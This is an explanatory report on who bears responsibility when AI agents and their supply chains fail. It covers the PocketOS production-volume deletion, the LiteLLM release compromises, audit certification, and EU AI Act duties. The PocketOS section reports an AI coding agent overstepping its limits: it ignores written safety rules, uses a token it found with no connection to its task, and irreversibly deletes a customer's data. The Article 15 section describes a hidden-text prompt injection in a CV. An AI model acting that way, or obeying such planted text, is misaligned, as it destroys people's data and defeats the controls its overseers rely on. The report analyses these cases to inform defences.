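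Early reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe three months of missing data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's relieved message about it. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. He doesn't say which copies Railway used for the recovery, or whether the ordinary backups were in the deleted volume. Either way, PocketOS had no recent backup it could restore for about three days. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

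### What rests on the founder's word

Railway confirms that it received a request, made with a valid account-wide token, to delete a production volume, that its API carried out the request immediately, and that it later restored the data. It could establish all of this from its own systems. The rest of the account concerns PocketOS's side, including the staging task, the search for a token, that token's purpose, the safety rules and the agent's explanation. Abdelwahab repeats parts of it but probably got them from Crane. Crane quotes the command and the agent's answer, but his post doesn't include a transcript of the session.

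Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when Railway restored the data, and neither company appears to have published one since. Live Science asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply when it published its article.

### Who could have prevented the deletion

Two weeks before the deletion, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explained what the company does to make agents safe and what it leaves to others. Cursor's promises appear below as Crane quotes them.

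| Party | What it promised | What it could enforce | What it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | To train Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous, with no guarantee that safeguards always work | How it trains the model, but nothing on PocketOS's computers or Railway's servers | That agents can misread what users want, but nothing about this token or volume |
| Agent vendor (Cursor) | Guardrails that "can stop" destructive commands, and advice to have a person approve privileged ones | Which commands the agent may run without approval | That a bug had let an agent ignore its limits in December 2025, according to Crane |
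| Infrastructure provider (Railway) | Volume backups, and 48 hours to undo a deletion on its dashboard | Token scopes, delays before deletion, and where it keeps backups | That the token had account scope and that the API deleted at once, but not what the token was for |
| Customer (PocketOS) | A working booking system for rental firms | Where it stored the token, which files the agent could read, and whether it kept backups elsewhere | What the token was for but, according to Crane, not what else it could do |

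The case against Anthropic is that its model made the bad decision. Anthropic says it rewards Claude in training for pausing rather than assuming, and that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. If Crane's account is accurate, the model guessed when it should have asked, and so failed by Anthropic's own standard. But one failure is little evidence of how often the training works, and no developer can promise that a model will never guess wrong. Anthropic is responsible for the guess but did not decide how much damage a single guess could do.

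Whether Cursor deserves blame depends on a setting that nobody has disclosed. If PocketOS had switched on Cursor's protections and the command ran anyway, Cursor sold a safeguard that didn't work, but if PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, Cursor did what its customer chose. Crane says the setup followed the vendors' recommendations, but he doesn't say whether the agent asked anyone to approve the request. He also lists earlier failures, including a bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Those failures make another one plausible, but they don't show that one occurred here.

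Railway bears the most responsibility. It controlled the last step before the data was deleted and could have added a delay there without knowing anything about agents. It had already recognised that people who delete a volume on its dashboard might change their minds. Railway's defence is that the request carried a valid token and looked like any other automated request, but a faulty script or a tired programmer could have sent the same request, so the delay was worth having anyway.

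Crane also quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who first wrote that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab writes that the API had always worked this way. If both are accurate, Cooper thought Railway enforced a limit that it did not, much as the finance director believed the expense assistant's model card.

PocketOS deserves some blame too. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the incident partly to PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to production. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer thought others would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file". Crane's excuse is that he did not know what the token could do. By Matthias's standard, a person who doesn't know the relevant facts lacks control, but Crane could have found out by using the token to read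 something unrelated to domain names. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its backups anywhere else, which is harder to excuse because the warning was in Railway's documentation.

Legal scholars sometimes assign liability to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm with the least effort. Railway was that party for the permanent loss of a volume, since it only had to extend an existing delay. PocketOS was best placed to prevent the agent's access to the token. There was therefore no responsibility gap in which nobody could have prevented the harm, even if each company could point to another that had also failed.

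Railway's repairs leave some of the risk in place. Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which seems right for an immediate and irreversible deletion of this kind, but an agent with an account-wide token could still interrupt a service until someone notices and undoes the change. He also recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of functions, so that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The fixed functions limit what an agent can do through that connection, but the agent at PocketOS bypassed the routes Railway had designed for it, and another agent could do the same if it finds an old token on the computer.

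### Anthropic's four components

Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers under a *shared responsibility model*. The provider typically protects the data centres and underlying software, while the customer looks after its own accounts, permissions and data. Under this model, the PocketOS token was mainly the customer's responsibility, but Railway bore some responsibility too because it designed the choices available to the customer and didn't make their consequences clear.

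Anthropic offers a finer division for agents. It describes four components, each of which can add to an agent's abilities and also serve as a point of oversight:

- The *model* is the trained system that reasons and makes decisions.
- The *harness*, in a wider sense than in the cyber tests, consists of the instructions and guardrails that the model works under.
- The *tools* are the services and applications that the model can use.
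- The *environment* is where the agent runs, along with the files, websites and systems it can reach there.

Anthropic warns that a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine even a well-trained model. The PocketOS deletion fits this warning closely. The model guessed, the harness's written rules did not stop it, Railway's API was a very permissive tool, and the environment contained a powerful token.

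The division is more useful for finding weak points than for deciding who should fix them, because a single component can involve more than one company. Cursor and PocketOS both wrote rules for the harness. PocketOS controlled the agent's environment, but Railway decided what a token found there could do. Anthropic says that security depends on choices by "every party involved", which is true but doesn't specify what each party must do.

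The harness also combines written instructions with software guardrails. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might require the user's confirmation before the agent submits a claim. A customer needs to know whether that requirement is a written instruction or a technical control.

Anthropic encourages customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent and the environments they let it work in. This sensible advice could not have helped PocketOS much with a permission it didn't know it had granted. Anthropic also acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests, and Claude Code addresses this with a planning mode in which the user approves the whole plan before the agent starts. A plan for the staging task at PocketOS would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, since the agent decided to do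 that only after meeting an obstacle. An approved plan would therefore have helped only if software had also stopped the agent from deviating from it.

### What the contracts say

In *Agentic AI* (February 2026), the law firm Clifford Chance identifies a contradiction in many technology agreements. The supplier controls "to a large degree" the agent's behaviour within the permissions the customer sets, yet the customer bears the compliance consequences if that behaviour breaks the law. The qualifications are important because in both incidents the permissions mattered at least as much as the agent's behaviour. At PocketOS, the customer had chosen the permissions without understanding them, and an infrastructure provider with no control over the agent had designed the available options.

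*Compliance* here means obeying laws and regulations, such as those on data protection or hiring. Clifford Chance also covers data loss, which was PocketOS's immediate problem. Suppliers commonly provide software "as is", without promising that it is reliable or suitable for the customer's purpose. Many contracts exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap all other liability at the fees the customer has paid. The firm's example of an excluded loss is a database deleted by a coding agent.

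Suppose a company pays 100 dollars a month for a coding agent, and the agent causes 50,000 dollars of damage in its sixth month. If the contract caps liability at the fees paid so far, the supplier would owe at most 600 dollars, or nothing if the contract also excludes loss of data. Apart from the harm to its reputation, the supplier then has little financial reason to spend money on preventing such accidents. A public complaint like Crane's may well put more pressure on a supplier than the contract does.

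Other law firms describe similar terms. Bristows says that agent contracts very likely contain broad exclusions for erroneous actions, and that suppliers' promises to compensate customers usually cover narrow matters such as copyright claims. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* explains why older contracts fit agents badly. Their drafters assumed that AI would produce an output and a person would decide what to do with it. With an agent, the person may find out only after it has acted. All three firms sell advice on such contracts, so they have reason to emphasise the gaps, but a customer can check their claims against its own contracts.

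PocketOS's contracts with Cursor and Railway may differ from this pattern, and Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. PocketOS is also a supplier. If its contracts with rental firms contain the usual exclusions, those firms would have to bear their own losses from that Saturday, although they had not chosen Cursor or Railway and had no access to the token. Statutes can override some contract terms, and the EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers.

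Clifford Chance recommends negotiating for higher liability caps, rights to inspect logs and the power to suspend an agent. It admits that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate, and a company the size of PocketOS buys such tools. Such a company has to rely on the firm's other advice and configure agents so they cannot reach sensitive systems or trigger irreversible actions. Some newer designs check each action before it runs, but much of this advice needs no new technology. PocketOS could have run the agent on a machine with no production tokens and kept a recent backup with a different provider.

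## LiteLLM's security certificates and the dispute over Delve

PocketOS lost its data after an agent found one powerful token. A company that uses many AI models holds many such keys, and it may keep them all in a *gateway*, a program that relays every request from its applications to a model. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that connects to more than 100 models and tracks each team's spending. An administrator can issue a key that works only with Anthropic's models, for example, and the gateway blocks requests made with it to any other provider. LiteLLM can also limit which tools an agent may call. Its customers therefore use it as a technical control, but a thief who breaks into it may find the keys to every service it connects to.

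In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into two LiteLLM releases. The company behind LiteLLM was advertising two well-known security certifications at the time. A public dispute had just begun over Delve, the compliance company that had reportedly handled them.

### How a security scanner exposed the publishing passwords

The attack started with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, said someone had used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions on 19 March, TechInformed reported. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated process that tests, builds and publishes new versions.

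*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies three weaknesses. LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to a known version, so the pipeline could fetch a malicious one. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases, which the scanner could read but did not need.

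On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's own. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran every time Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. A researcher at FutureSearch, which says it was the first to report the problem to PyPI, said a bug in the malware caused the crash that exposed it.

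Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the software in it. However, LiteLLM had not pinned its own scanner.

### Conflicting exposure figures

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital (2026) puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM's warning covers anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. The longest of these periods is the safest one for users to go by when deciding whether to replace their passwords, since replacing a password unnecessarily takes little effort.

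The number of victims is even less certain. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), published by Mozilla.ai, puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, and TechInformed found about 3.48 million in one day at the end of March. That daily rate works out to roughly 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 435,000 in three hours. Many of those would be downloads of older, pinned versions, and one company's automated systems can download the same package thousands of times.

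The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Both figures come from an AI-generated summary that names no source for them. The pipeline figure is very close to the usual number of downloads in three hours. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the figure as a count of infected systems.

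### How a SOC 2 report works

Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before they buy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. The accounting firm that examines a supplier issues an opinion, not a certificate, though people commonly call the supplier "SOC 2 certified".

The company's management first describes its system and controls and signs an *assertion* that the description is accurate and the controls meet the relevant criteria. An independent accounting firm then examines the evidence and gives its *opinion*. In a Type I report, the opinion covers whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

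Suppose a company states that a second engineer approves every release. For a Type I report, the auditor would read the rule and look at how the company has set up approvals. For a Type II report, the auditor might also check 25 of the year's 200 releases for a record of approval, and would list any missing record as an *exception*. The auditor can still give a clean opinion after judging that the company met the criteria despite the exceptions. If the failures are serious, the auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, which states where the company fell short, or an *adverse* one. Customers can't tell from a SOC 2 badge on a website whether the auditor found exceptions.

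Management also chooses what a SOC 2 report covers. Security is required, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. It decides which of its systems to include, and it can leave out the controls of its suppliers, such as a cloud host. It can also list precautions that customers have to take.

That last point matters for software that customers run on their own machines. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or required no login. An auditor could correctly find that LiteLLM manages its own systems well even while those gateways were insecure. Customers were not responsible for every weakness, however, as the paper also reports flaws in LiteLLM's code, including one that let a visitor open a session with an arbitrary token.

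### ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an *information security management system*, the way an organisation identifies security risks, decides what to do about them, assigns the work and reviews the results. An outside certification body audits this system and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a smaller audit each year. The customer usually sees only the certificate and a statement of its scope, not the test results that a Type II report contains.

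ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation needs a policy for AI, people responsible for it, and a process for assessing how its systems could affect others. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (2026) lists Microsoft, for its Copilot assistant, and Anthropic among the companies certifying under it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is accurate or an agent's token has a narrow scope. It is separate from the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires for some systems.

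### Which certificates LiteLLM held

In early 2025 LiteLLM listed its SOC 2 Type I and ISO 27001 certifications as complete and expected a Type II report by 15 April. By the time of the attack, according to TechInformed, its enterprise page described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", and another page offered all three reports to enterprise customers on request.

Six days after the attack, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would redo both certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. In September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* declared this recertification complete. The announcement doesn't mention ISO 27001, the auditor or the period the report covers.

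LiteLLM's current customer page, *Data Privacy and Security*, lists a SOC 2 Type II report as its only audit or certification. It does not list ISO/IEC 42001. LiteLLM also tells customers that it has an information security management system, but a company can have one without having it certified. LiteLLM claimed both credentials in March 2026 and now claims only SOC 2.

### The allegations against Delve

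Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. DeepDelver claims to work for one of those customers and to have investigated with people at others after learning by email that Delve had left confidential audit reports in a public spreadsheet.

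The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and that the audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers made-up board minutes and ready-made security incidents to enter as evidence. The leak reportedly included 494 SOC 2 reports. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, 493 of them were allegedly almost identical.

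Similar wording alone would prove little, since auditors have good reasons to reuse standard text. Identical test results for companies with different systems, or conclusions dated before the evidence, would be much harder to explain.

DeepDelver's most specific claims concern the author's own company. Delve's software let the company publish a page of security measures before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists) and data recovery exercises, neither of which happened. The author adds that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. If so, the company was also at fault, because its management has to sign the assertion in a SOC 2 report.

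Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and out-of-context screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*.

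The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". An investor can drop a company for many reasons, so the removal doesn't show whether the audits were sound. Neither TechInformed nor The Tech reported a ruling by a court, regulator or professional body when they covered the dispute that spring, and the allegations remain unproven.

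LiteLLM's connection to the dispute is fairly limited. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, but that doesn't establish that anyone invented evidence about LiteLLM. LiteLLM did not mention Delve when it announced its recertification.

### Auditor independence

Delve's defence depends on the auditors having been independent. The AICPA requires accountants who do this work to be independent "in fact and appearance", and ISO 27001 certification also requires an independent audit. In practice, whoever designs or runs a control must not also judge it. Compliance software may collect and organise evidence, but if it also drafts the conclusion, the auditor's signature adds very little assurance.

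Even an honest auditor has a commercial reason to be lenient, because the audited company pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Companies that pay for reviews of their own safety cases create the same incentive. A network of recommended auditors can strengthen it, because a firm that displeases the platform may lose all the clients the platform would have sent it, not just one. DeepDelver says that more than 99 percent of Delve's recent customers went through just two audit firms. If that is accurate, those firms stood to lose a lot of business by displeasing Delve, although this alone doesn't show that they did poor work.

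LiteLLM's customers can check some of this themselves. The full SOC 2 report should identify the accounting firm, the period covered and the exceptions, and a customer can ask the firm whether it issued the report and how it chose its tests.

### Would a sound audit have stopped the March attack?

Suppose the allegations against Delve are false and LiteLLM's auditor did careful work. The attack would probably still have succeeded.

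The SOC 2 criteria are general. They require a company to restrict access to its systems and manage the risks from its suppliers, but no criterion requires it to pin the version of a scanner. The auditor mainly tests the controls that management has listed. If LiteLLM had listed "we scan our software for vulnerabilities before each release", the records of Trivy's scans, including the scan in which it read the publishing passwords, would have counted as evidence that the control worked.

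TechInformed points to CC 9.2, a SOC 2 criterion under which auditors can report that a company manages its vendors badly. The criterion could have applied here, but companies tend to build their vendor lists from contracts and invoices, so a free scanner, which comes with neither, would probably be left off.

A more technical auditor might have asked which steps of the pipeline could read the publishing passwords, and learned that all of them could. The malicious version of Trivy was only five days old, but this weakness may have been there for an auditor to find earlier. A sound audit therefore had some chance of preventing the theft, but customers had no good reason to count on it. LiteLLM could have prevented this attack far more easily by pinning Trivy to a fixed version or running it where it couldn't read the passwords.

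If someone did fabricate the earlier audits, that would be a serious wrong even if it had nothing to do with the stolen passwords. Customers would have paid for software relying on a false document, and lost any chance that a real auditor would notice the problem.

### The October compromise

For its new SOC 2 report, LiteLLM used a different compliance company and an auditor it described as independent. On 21 October, six weeks after the company announced the report, attackers again got malware into a LiteLLM release. In March they had bypassed the release pipeline and uploaded their versions directly, but this time the pipeline published the malicious version.

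*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by the company's own investigators, traces the attack to 27 May, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for running agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The key was still usable more than three months later, when LiteLLM published the report.

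On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform needed a token only so that its agents could propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

Normally, an authorised engineer started a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the malicious release and another's to approve it. An auditor who later sampled that release would have found a complete approval record naming two engineers.

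Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule anyway. The attacker did use that token to disable another safeguard. After failing to get approval for a change to the release software, they switched off the restrictions and pushed the change through. The office device was a strong control against a stolen engineer's token, but only as long as nobody stole the owner's token too.

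After March, LiteLLM also started signing its container images so that users could detect a fake even if someone stole its publishing passwords. But in October, as LiteLLM put it, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version, so anyone who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid.

The new SOC 2 report could have been sound despite all of this. A Type II report covers a period that has already ended, and LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule only in October. Management may have left the agent platform out of scope because it was experimental, even though it held the most powerful token in the company. An auditor who tested how LiteLLM handled exposed keys might have found the one from May, but only if the period and the sample included it.

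LiteLLM has since had the security firm Trail of Bits review its software for flaws, and announced on 23 November that fixes were coming (LiteLLM, 2026). For a customer worried about another attack, such a review is probably more informative than another SOC 2 report, as long as it also covers the release pipeline and the accounts that control it.

### AIUC-1 and the systems around an agent

Unlike these standards, AIUC-1 was written to test how an AI agent behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful or invented answers, and call tools it shouldn't use. The certificate lasts a year, but testers must retest the agent at least every three months. The company seeking the certificate pays for it, and an accredited audit firm also checks that company's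 policies and safeguards.

Quarterly testing suits agents better than a yearly audit, because developers may change an agent's model or tools every few weeks. The link to insurance could also help, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want strict tests. But a company that earns money from certification also has a reason to want many customers to pass.

A test of the agent can still miss the systems it relies on. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors need to examine how components affect one another, in what they call a *cascade*. They compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, in which it is hard to pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. They mostly discuss components that change a model's inputs or outputs, but they add that a full audit would also have to cover access controls, usage limits and request routing. Those are the main jobs of a gateway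 such as LiteLLM.

On 24 March a company could have lost every key in its gateway without any change in its agent's behaviour. Testers who examined the agent the day before and the day after would have got the same results. To cover the gateway, they would have to test it directly, for instance by using a key limited to Anthropic's models to request another provider's model. A refusal would be good evidence that the gateway enforces that limit, but the testers would still need to find out who else holds its master key.

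## How the EU AI Act divides proof from operation

LiteLLM's management chose to seek a SOC 2 report and could decide what it covered. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves companies less choice. It specifies what evidence must exist for a high-risk AI system, who must produce it, and who must keep the system within its limits afterwards. The Act's duties fall mainly on the deployer and the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

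Suppose a supplier builds an agent on another company's language model and sells it to a hotel chain. The agent reads job applications, ranks the applicants and can email rejections. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, so the supplier is the provider of a high-risk system. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the supplier's and the hotel chain's duties until December 2027.

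### Documents and working controls

A document is enough for some of these duties, while others require something that works:

| Duty | Who owes it | What a document can cover | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Supplier | All of it | Nothing further |
| Logging (Article 12) | Supplier | Nothing | Software that records events automatically |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Supplier | Measures that the supplier leaves to the hotel chain | Controls for overriding or stopping the agent |
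| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Supplier | The declared accuracy figures | Resistance to errors and attacks |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Supplier | Nearly all of it | Nothing beyond the controls above |
| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Hotel chain | Notices to applicants | Trained overseers, stored logs, and measures that keep use within the instructions |

The technical documentation is much fuller than a model card. It covers the agent's purpose, design, data, known limits, oversight measures and cybersecurity, and it includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The supplier must finish it before the first sale and keep it up to date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows smaller companies to use a simplified form.

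The supplier can't describe training data it has never seen. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) explains that the developer of the underlying model must publish a summary of that data, while the supplier documents only the layers it controls, such as data it used to adapt the model. The two companies must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs.

Article 12 requires the agent itself to be able to record events, and a policy of keeping records would not satisfy it. The Act does not list the events that recruitment software must record, so the supplier decides whether the log shows which recruiter released a rejection or only when the email went out.

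Article 15 also requires a working control. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first. The supplier needs measures that resist such manipulation, because documenting the danger would not stop it. But the Act only requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and Paul and Nandy point out that it sets no number. If the agent resists 95 of 100 test attacks, nobody can tell from Article 15 alone whether that is enough.

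Article 9 sets an order of preference for cases where the supplier could use either a document or a control. The supplier must first remove or reduce risks through the design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and last provide information to the deployer.

### Who releases a rejection

Under Article 14, the people overseeing the agent must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, but the Act does not require a person to approve each rejection. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for hiring to the one they wrote for most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a match.

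A rejection email is hard to reverse, because the applicant may have taken another job by the time a recruiter sends a second email. The EU's data protection law also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. The supplier therefore has good reason to let the agent draft rejections and have a recruiter release them.

The supplier can do this with software that holds every draft until a recruiter releases it, or it can leave the agent able to send emails on its own and state in the instructions that a recruiter must check each draft. Article 14 allows measures built into the system, measures left to the deployer, or both. With instructions alone, the hotel chain, like the company with the expense assistant, would be relying on a written limit that the system doesn't enforce. Since holding an email is technically easy, the supplier would struggle to justify using only instructions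 under Article 9.

Paul and Nandy argue that human oversight can't keep pace with agents, because an agent can retrieve information, score a risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds. That is a problem for the steps inside the ranking, but not for the email, which can wait for review. A recruiter with 400 drafts to clear before lunch is the bigger worry. The supplier must design the agent so that recruiters can remain aware of their tendency to trust its output too much, but this awareness does little to help a recruiter with a long queue.

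### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before the first sale, the supplier must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, the supplier does this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent in a public EU database.

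This is mostly a review of documents. They include signed test reports, but the supplier chooses most of the tests. The supplier could complete every step without ever trying to make the agent send a rejection that no recruiter has released.

A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It examines the provider's quality management and documentation, can obtain access to training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests are inadequate. The provider pays for the assessment, so the notified body has some of the same incentive to be lenient as a SOC 2 auditor, although the authority can withdraw its designation.

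The hotel chain can't count on such a check. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body. Lawmakers wrote in 2024 that outside assessment should stay limited "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience was mainly in product safety. That was a fair reason at the time, but it weakens as more organisations learn to test AI systems.

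A supplier that assesses itself still answers to regulators. Authorities can demand its documentation and logs, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for smaller companies). The supervisor would normally be a national authority, or the Commission's AI Office if the developer of the underlying model had also built the recruitment agent. But most of this supervision happens after the sale, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain.

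The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical credit-advice chatbot whose owner rebuilds its library of reference documents three weeks after the assessment. Its error rate rises from 4 to 9 percent, yet they think no new assessment is due because the model hasn't changed. That conclusion seems hasty, because an unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, even when the model stays the same, and more than doubling the error rate might well affect compliance. But they are right that the law doesn't settle such cases clearly, and a provider that doesn't monitor its system wouldn't notice the rise.

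### The hotel chain's duties

Article 26 requires the hotel chain to take technical and organisational measures to use the agent as instructed, and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Authority matters because a junior recruiter who notices strange rankings may not feel entitled to stop a hiring round, much as OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue.

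The hotel chain must also:

- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- make sure the data it feeds into the agent is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
- inform the supplier and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk

A public hospital using the same agent would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but a private hotel chain generally would not.

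The supplier completes its assessment before the hotel chain has issued the agent any credentials. If the supplier's software holds every rejection, but the hotel chain gives the agent a mailbox token that it can use outside that software, the agent can send emails directly and bypass the hold. The hotel chain is responsible for this under Article 26, but it doesn't have to carry out its own conformity assessment or record a test of the token before it switches the agent on. The Act makes somebody responsible for each side of the connection, but it doesn't require anyone to produce evidence that the two sides work together.

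### When a deployer becomes a provider

The hotel chain can take on the supplier's duties without meaning to. Article 25 sets out three ways this can happen.

The simplest way for the hotel chain to count as the provider is to put its own name on the agent, although a contract can leave the provider's work with the supplier.

It also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification. If its engineers remove the hold on rejections, and the supplier never planned for this, the agent no longer has the oversight that the supplier assessed. If the supplier offered a switch for turning off the hold and covered that setting in its assessment, using the switch would probably not count as a substantial modification.

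The third way may well be the most common. A manager connects the company's ordinary office assistant to the applications mailbox and asks it to rank candidates and reject the weakest. The assistant's maker never sold it as recruitment software, but the hotel chain has given it a high-risk purpose. The chain would then take on all the supplier's duties, including technical documentation, logging and the conformity assessment, probably without knowing it.

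Since the July amendments, the original provider's duty to help includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A provider that breaks this duty can be fined. The duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the maker of an office assistant has a strong incentive to put this in its terms. The manager could still connect the mailbox, but the hotel chain would then have to prove the safety of a product it didn't build, without a right to the maker's help.

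### Later dates and late standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. The July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

The main reason for the postponement was the lack of *harmonised standards*, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume at the outset that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement should give companies the standards before the rules take effect. In July 2026 lawmakers were still citing the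 standards' "delayed availability".

The recruitment supplier may assess itself with or without a harmonised standard. A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that the Commission has adopted. For the supplier, the delay mainly means having no agreed way to interpret terms like "appropriate". The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that some AI companies hold doesn't solve this, because an international standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

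Many older systems are also exempt from the new deadline. If the supplier lawfully sells its first agent before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This exemption makes sense for a machine that is finished when it leaves the factory. An agent changes far more often, and the amending law doesn't specify whether a new underlying model or a rewritten prompt is a significant change of design. Replacing the model surely should count, because the old test results would be very weak evidence about the new agent. A supplier that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to argue that it doesn't count, or to put off improvements.

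### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The developer of the model that the recruitment agent runs on has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendments did not postpone them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. More duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

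Article 55 requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

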